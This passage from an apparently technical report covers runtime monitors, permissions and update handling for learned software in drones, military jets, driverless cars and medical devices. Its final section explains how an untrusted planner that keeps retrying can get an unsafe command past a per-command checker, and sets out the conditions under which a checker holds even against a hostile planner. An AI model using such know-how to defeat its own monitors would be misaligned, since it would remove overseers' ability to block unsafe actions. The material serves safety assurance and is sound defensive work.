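In de Niz's version, the unverified controller runs inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A verified program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machine and keeps the controller out of the enforcer's memory. A controller that hangs could still leave the vehicle without a command, so the hypervisor also runs a timer that the controller cannot alter. When the timer runs out, a trusted routine sends a safe command. If the motors need a command within 100 milliseconds and the routine takes up to 10, the timer must run out within 90 milliseconds.

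Every program on the computer depends on the partition, so the partition needs its own strong evidence of reliability. A formally verified operating-system core such as seL4 can provide much of that evidence, and Cofer (2022) describes tools that help systems engineers build on such verified code. In an earlier project on air-vehicle software, Cofer and colleagues (2018) gave professional penetration testers all the designs, source code and analysis results, then used the testers' findings to improve the next version.

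Partitioning doesn't help when the whole computer loses power or overheats. A separate computer for the monitor would protect against more failures, and its weight would hardly matter on a 25 kg drone.

### NASA Langley's proofs of switching logic

The switching logic is simple enough to prove correct. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a proof-checking program to establish general rules for it. The rules treat the untrusted controller as a black box. To use them for the drone, the company would have to prove four things:

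1. The drone starts inside the area, and is either farther from the edge than the trigger threshold or still able to stop in time.
2. Whatever the planner does between two checks by the monitor, the drone stays inside the area. If it has crossed the threshold, it can still stop in time.
3. When the stopping mode takes over from there, the drone never leaves the area.
4. When the stopping mode hands back control, the drone is farther from the edge than the threshold.

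The interval between checks matters because the monitor can react only when it checks. If it checks once a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between checks. In one of the NASA examples, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found they had to limit the interval to the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

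Suppose both drones in that example fly at between 5 and 15 metres per second, the follower brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor checks every half second, and the minimum distance is 30 metres. In the worst case, the follower gains 5 metres before the next check and 12.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must act when the gap is 47.5 metres. The formula printed in the paper gives 42 metres, which would let the gap shrink to 24.5 metres. The error is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the checked proof, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe monitor and believe it had been proved safe. An assessor should compare the monitor's code with the formula the proof checker accepted.

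In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft turns back towards the middle of a circular area. At 20 metres per second and about 11 degrees of turn per second, its turning circle is 200 metres across. With a check every half second, the buffer around the planner's zone must be 210 metres wide. The models in these examples leave out wind and sensor errors, which the company would have to add.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

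Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has demonstrated several monitors working together on a taxiing aircraft, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the aircraft steered by that estimate (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

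| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings to estimate the distance from the centreline | By preference |
| Conventional vision | Finds the painted line from its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings, starting from the last good estimate | When GPS and vision are both unavailable |
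| Confidence | Judges whether the network's input resembles its training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The two position estimates drift at different rates. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second puts the GPS estimate 6 metres out, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the inertial estimate 18 metres out. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for short gaps.

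The system could order normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct its estimate, which can avoid a stop on the runway.

To simulate a defect, the team trained the network badly on purpose. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes related tests with Boeing, in simulation and on a small aircraft. The aircraft steered around an obstacle, and when something obscured its camera, it stopped until it could safely continue.

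The demonstration is good evidence that simple monitors can catch serious errors in a learned system. It does not establish a failure rate, and because the team chose the defects, it provides little evidence about causes that could make the network and its monitors fail together. If the vision monitor used the network's camera, for example, a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The network would also still need its own assurance work. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) combines monitoring with statistical analysis to help a similar network meet EASA's objectives.

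Cofer also asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the learned component. They could for taxiing, because the centreline is fixed and its position is mapped.

### When the monitor has to see

People and other aircraft are not on the map. If a network fails to detect a person, a monitor can catch the mistake only if it has another way to detect that person. But engineers used a network because they could not write ordinary code to recognise people. Fenn and colleagues call this a circularity, since developers need assured perception to check perception.

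A monitor could instead estimate when the network is likely to be wrong, for example because an image looks unlike the network's training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such monitors are themselves learned. It is also hard to write a requirement for catching an ordinary-looking image that the network misreads.

One reply is that the monitor can do an easier task than the main system, using a different sensor. In Perception Simplex, the monitor uses a laser and only has to detect a solid object ahead. Critics cited by Fenn and colleagues argue that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor. They are probably right, but the monitor doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a post to determine that the car should brake. The drawback is needless stops, as in the parked-car tests.

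Engineers can also check whether several measurements agree. GPS receivers do this with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which compares signals from more satellites than the receiver needs to find its position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts RAIM to a network that locates features in camera images and estimates the uncertainty of each location. If the features are the four corners of a runway, their places in the image supply eight numbers, two more than are needed to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. If no possible view of the runway fits all four corners, at least one is wrong. But if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway of the same shape for the runway, all four may fit perfectly. The uncertainty estimates can also fail, because the network may report low uncertainty for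 a corner it has located incorrectly.

Other methods help with smaller errors. One method for cars enlarges the box a network draws around each object by enough to contain the whole object, given the errors measured during training. Fenn and colleagues note that this cannot help with an object the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge. A separate light sensor could stop the drone at dusk, but only if someone had already discovered that its camera network works badly in the dark.

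The objection therefore holds wherever a learned detector is the only way to sense a hazard. It has little force against the drone's boundary monitor, which needs only a position and a map. It would apply fully if the company opened the quarry to walkers and relied on a camera network to avoid flying over them. For now the company relies on a fence and a locked gate to keep people out, and the boundary monitor does not detect whether the gate has been left open.

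## Deciding what the software may do in live operation

Tests and proofs can give the survey company good reason to trust its boundary protection, but the protection can't detect a walker who has climbed the quarry fence. The safety engineer must therefore also decide where the drone may fly, how much of the route the planner may change, and what the operator must do. Test pilots, aviation regulators and driverless-taxi companies have had to set similar rules for software that nobody has fully verified.

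### Forms of limited permission

| Permission | What speaks for it | When it stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | A person checks each output before it has any effect | The person runs out of time or stops checking |
| Limited authority | The software can move the vehicle only slightly away from a safe plan | Small changes add up |
| Bounded control | Trusted software blocks unsafe commands, whatever the untrusted software does | The trusted software cannot detect the hazard |
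| A human ready to take over | People can deal with situations that nobody planned for | Trouble develops faster than the person can react |
| Restricted places and conditions | There are fewer people to hurt and fewer situations to test | Conditions change during the trip |
| Test flights only | Specialists expect failures and prepare for them | Someone treats a good test record as permission for ordinary use |

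The survey company could get much of the planner's benefit by using it only for advice. The planner would draw the whole route before take-off, and a short hand-written program would check every leg against the boundary. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) similarly says that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But a planner used only before take-off could not change the route when the wind changed.

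Limited authority would allow the planner some rerouting, such as moving each waypoint up to 20 metres from a route the operator had approved. The limit has to apply to the total distance from that route. If it applied to each change separately, a planner that made one change a second could be 1,200 metres away after a minute. Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, but the software could activate repeatedly.

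### The X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School combines several of these permissions on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents (trained programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres) have flown it since December 2022. According to The Air Current, the system that protects the aircraft from them was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going wrong at first, then slowly improve.

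The trips keep experiments well inside the range of flight an F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes further limits for a proposed formation-flying test with a neural network. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and clear weather, between a minimum and a maximum altitude that kept it away from terrain. If another aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take control until that aircraft had gone.

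This protection let developers change the agents very quickly. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Nobody could repeat DO-178C's verification work at that pace. But the team did not change the safety trips, so the evidence for them stayed valid. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

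DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first agents flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. They had no major problems but behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. In September 2023 an agent flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, too little time for a safety pilot to notice and correct a mistake. The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights. Officials withheld the win-loss record, citing national security, as Breaking Defense reported in *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

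The newer tests have used real sensors. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts over eight flights but does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, at the same time, the school tested extra rules to stop autonomous software from breaking limits that its users set.

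A harder test of protection took place in September 2024, when a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. As the predicted path gets closer to a limit, the filter gives more weight to the turn and less to the pilot. In its simplest form, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, the calculation is

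command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command.

Suppose the pilot rolls towards the boundary at 40 degrees per second, the turn requires a roll of 20 degrees per second the other way, and λ is 0.75. The aircraft then rolls away from the boundary at 5 degrees per second.

The filter also had to keep the load on the pilot below 4 g. A level turn at a bank angle φ produces 1/cos φ g, so a 60-degree bank produces 2 g and a 75-degree bank produces 3.9 g. At 200 metres per second, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary would need about 2.4 kilometres to turn parallel to it at 60 degrees of bank, or 1.1 kilometres at 75 degrees, plus the distance it covered while rolling into the turn. In one test the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees, leaving almost no margin below the 4 g limit.

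The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and boundaries in all 14 tests, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter limited the command, but the aircraft did not follow it exactly. A company that limits a drone's commanded speed should likewise leave a margin, because the drone may fly faster than commanded.

These flights are good evidence that older, simpler software and a trained pilot can make it safe to test unverified agents. They are much weaker evidence about combat. The safety trips protect the aircraft but do not check whether the agent has chosen the right target or a sensible tactic. A real opponent would not fly to an agreed plan and might jam the sensors. The agent might also need manoeuvres outside the test limits. In an aircraft with nobody aboard, there would be no safety pilot to take control after a trip.

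### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets that take orders from the pilot of a crewed fighter. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to one of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, and its software turned the instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

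The programme separates its software into safety-critical flight autonomy and mission autonomy, which directs the aircraft. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* quotes the official in charge, Timothy Helfrich, making this distinction. The evidence each type needs depends on the harm it can do.

| | Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Take off, follow a flight path, land | Turn a pilot's order into a series of actions |
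| Worst mistake | The aircraft goes out of control | The aircraft flies well, but to the wrong place or against the wrong target |
| Evidence needed | Design-time assurance that covers every permitted speed, weight and load | Tests in varied and unexpected situations, and trusted limits on where it may fly and when it may fire |

A shared standard for connecting flight software to mission software lets the Air Force put different mission software on the same aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that developers can then update the mission software often without compromising the aircraft's basic safety. This holds only for dangers the flight software can block. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, says its mission software can reroute around no-fly zones (*Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, Air & Space Forces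 Magazine). If nothing else enforces those zones, a bug in the mission software could send an aircraft with no other faults into one. The survey drone would have the same weakness without its monitor.

Mission autonomy is harder to test because it replaces a pilot's judgement. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) points out that the US Navy clears an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. The commanding officer who qualifies that pilot trusts the pilot's decisions when something unexpected happens. Costello analysed flight tests of a system that chose landing sites for a helicopter. The system landed successfully in controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated.

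An official review has attributed one CCA crash to software, and the fault was in the flight autonomy. General Atomics' YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is separate from the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), and was newly designed, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Putting a program on the safety-critical side of the design doesn't make it trusted. The survey drone could have the same kind of fault if the company fitted a heavier camera than the autopilot's manufacturer had tested.

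The Air Force accepts some losses during development, and slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center list "risk tolerant flight test" among the programme's practices. Accepting some losses is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert. The public evidence suggests that combat use is still some way off. The YFQ-42A fired its first air-to-air missile at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* on 1 December.

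### EASA's levels and the human's role

Civil regulators cannot accept losses like these over towns. EASA ties its expectations to the part a person plays.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps someone gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
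| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Works with it and oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Has little or no part in real time |

The engineer should treat the drone's planner as level 3, not level 2, even if an operator is watching a screen. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. The drone's operator would have about four seconds to notice and correct a turn towards the boundary.

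### How driverless cars get permission

Some taxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which would put them at EASA's level 3. There is no finished method of verifying learned software, so their developers rely on a safety case, road testing and permits that limit where the taxis operate.

California issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a service to the public. Before driverless testing, it needs a communication link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. The state relies heavily on the company's own account of its technology. Revised rules, which the state's motor vehicle department first proposed in April 2025, require a safety case and, for cars, 50,000 test miles at each stage.

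By the test-time formula, driving 50,000 miles without a failure supports a failure rate of at most one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. The required mileage can therefore catch a bad system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so the decision depends mostly on the safety case.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, describes what such a safety case should contain for a vehicle with no human driver. The safety case is an assurance argument like the one for the drone's protection, with claims such as "the car yields to people crossing the road". The standard lists subjects the developer must address, including unusual road users, damaged sensors and maintenance mistakes. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in the argument. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance and requires no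 particular technology, so it can cover a learned system that DO-178C's objectives do not fit.

The weakness of this approach is that people can write a convincing argument for something they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. An assessor should therefore try to prove the claim false, as the pilot did with the X-62A's limits.

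US federal regulators do not approve new car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall afterwards. A bill in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require a safety case for automated driving systems. The newest international text, a UN regulation drafted for adoption in June 2026, combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a clearer target than most: automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching drivers overall.

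### Is stopping at the roadside enough?

A driverless car that can't continue has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping at the roadside. Being able to stop is a big advantage over an aircraft, and it is usually enough on a quiet street, but it may not be on a fast road. A driver at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop, so a car that has stopped in its lane 80 metres beyond a blind bend is likely to be hit.

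Pulling over can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer, but the software couldn't determine that without accurate perception, which had just failed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

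A stop that is safe for one car can also cause problems when many cars stop at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Waymo said its cars could cross such junctions but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut had caused a surge of requests. Stopping is an adequate fallback only if the car can use the parts that still work to choose a suitable place, and enough people are available to help it move again.

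### When a person has to take over

Uber relied on a person as the fallback in its test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
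| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software kept changing its classification, and ignored her earlier movement each time it did |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car began to slow and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

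The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second wait to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, assuming the operator would deal with real emergencies. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared instead of waiting, it would have hit her at roughly 15 miles per hour or missed her.

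The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little action against complacency. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, leaving no independent protection.

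The operator's distraction was extreme, but even people who try to pay attention lose focus over time. Better software can make the person watching it a less reliable fallback, because a car that drives well for hours gives that person almost nothing to do, and each uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary.

Drivers also need time to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to and there was no emergency. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer one. Under a UN regulation for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, the driver generally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. Some drivers in the simulator study needed longer than that, so the car has to be able to stop safely without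 them.

The X-62A's safety pilots were much better placed to take over than Uber's operator. They flew short, planned tests and expected the agents to make mistakes. More importantly, the trips stabilised the aircraft before handing it over, whereas Uber's software gave its operator a fifth of a second to respond. A person can be a useful fallback if trusted software has already put the vehicle in a state that will stay safe until they take over.

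### A permission for the drone

The engineer can now write a permission that lets the planner change the route without approval and doesn't rely on the operator to catch a bad waypoint. The operator can still help by looking for people inside the fence.

The engineer adds a separate circuit in case the autopilot freezes. It cuts power to the motors if the drone crosses the edge of the permitted area. With a 10 metre per second tailwind, the drone could travel 7.5 metres before the circuit cut power and another 113 metres as it fell. Adding 3 metres for position error gives about 123 metres, ignoring air resistance. The engineer therefore sets the edge 150 metres back from the road, and the company keeps people out of the strip between them.

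The permission does not take effect yet because the planner has flown only 300 of the 3,000 error-free hours it needs. Until it has flown the rest, its role in commercial surveys is limited to proposing routes before take-off for a person to approve. It may change routes freely on trial flights over a closed site with no public road nearby.

| Term | What the permission says |
| --- | --- |
| Start | After 3,000 representative trial hours in which the planner never heads out of bounds, and 30,000 varied tests of the protection without a failure |
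| Software | The tested version of the planner only, with a current proof that all its waypoints lie inside the permitted area |
| Authority | The planner may choose waypoints at a height of 100 metres and an airspeed of up to 15 metres per second. It may not change the boundary, the monitor's settings or the landing site |
| Place | The fenced quarry site, at least 150 metres from the road, excluding the strip beside the quarry wall where GPS is unreliable |
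| Conditions | Daylight, no rain, wind below 10 metres per second and good GPS reception |
| Load | Only cameras and batteries that the autopilot's manufacturer has tested, with a total weight of no more than 25 kg |
| Protection | A level B monitor on its own computer, checked before every flight, with a trigger threshold that it recalculates from the drone's speed |
| First fallback | Stop and hold position, then return home or land while enough battery remains. Return home after a second intervention on the same flight |
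| Last fallback | Cut power to the motors if the drone crosses the edge |
| Operator | Lock the gate and check the site before take-off, watch for people, and order the drone to stop if anyone enters. Supervise one drone at a time |
| Suspension | Ground the drone if it leaves the permitted area, the protection fails a check, or anyone finds that a condition above was not met |

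## Handling updates and in-service evidence

The drone's permission covers only the version of the planner that the company tested, and the company will soon want to change the planner. Each new survey adds training data, the autopilot's manufacturer will fix bugs, and customers may ask for flights in stronger wind. The existing flight hours, tests and proofs concern the old software, so someone has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

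### Changing written code

When written code changes, engineers use a change-impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. They start from the changed lines and follow the links between requirements, code and tests to find everything the change could affect. Then they repeat the tests for those parts, and usually a standard set for the rest of the program.

Suppose the autopilot's manufacturer lowers the "battery low" limit from 30% to 25% because a new battery holds more charge. Only one number changes, but the engineers have several things to do:

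1. Update the requirement, and repeat the tests around the new limit.
2. Find every other part of the program that uses the limit, such as the rule for choosing a landing site.
3. Look for assumptions that depended on the old limit. Someone may have planned on the drone having enough charge to hold position for two minutes on its way home.
4. Confirm that the program still meets its deadlines and fits in its memory.

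Most of the old evidence still applies. For example, the code that keeps the drone level never reads the battery limit, so its tests are still valid. The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because the assumption may not be written down anywhere.

### Retraining a network

A trained network has no such links to follow. A very simple learned model shows why this matters. Suppose a planner learns from past surveys how far to stay from the edge, using a straight line:

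margin = a + b × wind speed

Training finds the a and b that minimise the total squared error. The company then adds one survey, flown in an 8 metre-per-second wind with a 24-metre margin, and retrains the model.

| Wind (m/s) | Margin in the surveys (m) | Learned margin before (m) | Learned margin after (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 23.2 |
| 6 | 28 | 28 | 24.8 |
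| 8 | 24 (new) | 32 | 26.4 |

The margin at 6 metres per second fell by more than 3 metres, although nobody changed the data for that wind speed. If a test at that speed required at least 25 metres, the old model would pass and the new one would fail. Every prediction uses the same a and b, so new data at one wind speed can change the prediction at any other. A neural network has thousands of weights and can often fit a new survey while changing its other predictions less, but nobody can tell from the weights where its behaviour has changed.

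Average scores can hide such changes. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a lung disease. The update added a second network and some patient data, so it was a larger change than retraining. The versions agreed on 290 of 300 patients. The published totals imply that eight of the other ten answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. That is a good result for a tool that supports a doctor's judgement, but if an update to the planner introduced two new mistakes, one could be a route over the road.

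After retraining, the company has to repeat all its tests of the planner. The boundary proof takes minutes and the grid check takes ten hours, so the 3,000 hours of trials make up almost all of the testing time.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update can also cause a fault in a function it did not change. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing. The feature had not caused this before the update. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

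A change-impact analysis should have listed the feature, because it relied on the changed predictions. Someone would still have had to think to test it with a stopped school bus.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring picked up the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal schedule. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions.

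NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 14 million between the wide release and the start of the fix. Crash statistics from those miles would not have revealed the fault, because it caused no crashes.

The fix was harder to check than to install. Waymo believed it was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December the Austin school district lent seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. Even if each car had met a bus every minute and made no mistakes,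 the 480 encounters would only have supported a claim that the failure rate was at most one in 160.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix could not have prevented this human error.

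In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. The drone company should likewise check that a fix stops the drone from heading for the road, not only that it removes the bug the company found.

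### Freezing the software or approving changes in advance

The company could avoid these problems by never changing the planner. Its evidence about the planner would then stay valid as long as conditions stayed the same, and the flight hours would keep adding up. But the quarry will change. Digging may move the edge of the pit, and a new steel shed may reflect GPS signals. Known bugs would also remain. If Waymo had been unable to change its software, it would have had to either let its cars keep passing school buses or take them off the road.

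A regulator can instead approve a range of changes before anyone makes them. The clearest model is from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a plan with three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without applying again.

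| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the drone company might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain on new surveys of the same quarry, with the same five inputs and the same size of network |
| Modification protocol | How to manage data, retrain, test and release | Repeat the boundary proof, the grid check and a fixed set of simulated flights, then fly 3,000 trial hours |
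| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Better routes in autumn winds, with a risk of new errors in light wind |

Fibresolve's developers updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original, which were to detect the disease in more than 30% of patients who had it and rule it out in more than 80% of those who didn't. It also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below the original on either measure. It scored slightly higher than the original on both. The old version still handles patients whose lung-capacity measurement is missing.

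If the developers compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 9 points and still pass, for a total loss of 45. The plan's fixed targets prevent that. If the developers test every future version on the same 300 patients, they will gradually tune the software to those patients.

The approach is also new. The FDA did not finalise its guidance on such plans until December 2024, though *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 devices with one among 168 authorised that year.

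For the drone, a plan like this would suit changes that affect route quality. A comparison of 300 cases can detect a large loss of accuracy, but it can't show that the new planner will send the drone over the road less than once in 1,000 hours.

### Replacing the planner freely

The company might prefer to base its whole safety case on the boundary protection and change the planner freely. The X-62A team did something close to this when it rewrote its agents between flights and left the safety trips unchanged. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) establishes when such a safety case is valid and shows that a common way of checking commands makes it invalid.

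In that method, a checker tests each proposed command separately, perhaps with a learned model or a batch of random simulations. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. A planner proposes an unsafe command, the checker rejects it, and the planner tries another. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k unsafe commands is

1 − 0.95^k.

If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe plan on each try, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even when the planner isn't hostile. Retrying adds no risk if the checker would either accept every try or reject every try, but in the worst case the 5% chances add up and acceptance is certain within 20 tries.

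Wan and colleagues prove that the safety case holds for any planner, even one designed to defeat the checker, under these conditions:

- The checker works out the whole set of commands it will allow, and that set contains no command that would leave the vehicle unable to recover. A 5% error rate must then mean a 5% chance that the set contains any unsafe command at all.
- The planner has no other way to control the vehicle, and nothing it reports can loosen the check. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence would break this condition.
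- Engineers have shown before use that the recovery function works from every state in which it might have to take over.

The proof of the first condition is that the worst possible planner will choose an unsafe command if the set contains one, and no planner can choose one if the set contains none.

The chance of a safety breach during a flight is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the vehicle's true position or speed ever falls outside the range the checker assumes, each ε is the chance of a mistake in calculating the set at one step, and η is the chance that the evidence about the recovery is wrong. The ε terms add up quickly. With one waypoint a second, a half-hour flight has 1,800 steps, so a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake at each step allows a breach on one flight in 556. If the checker uses a fixed calculation instead of random samples, and engineers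 have verified that calculation, the ε terms are zero.

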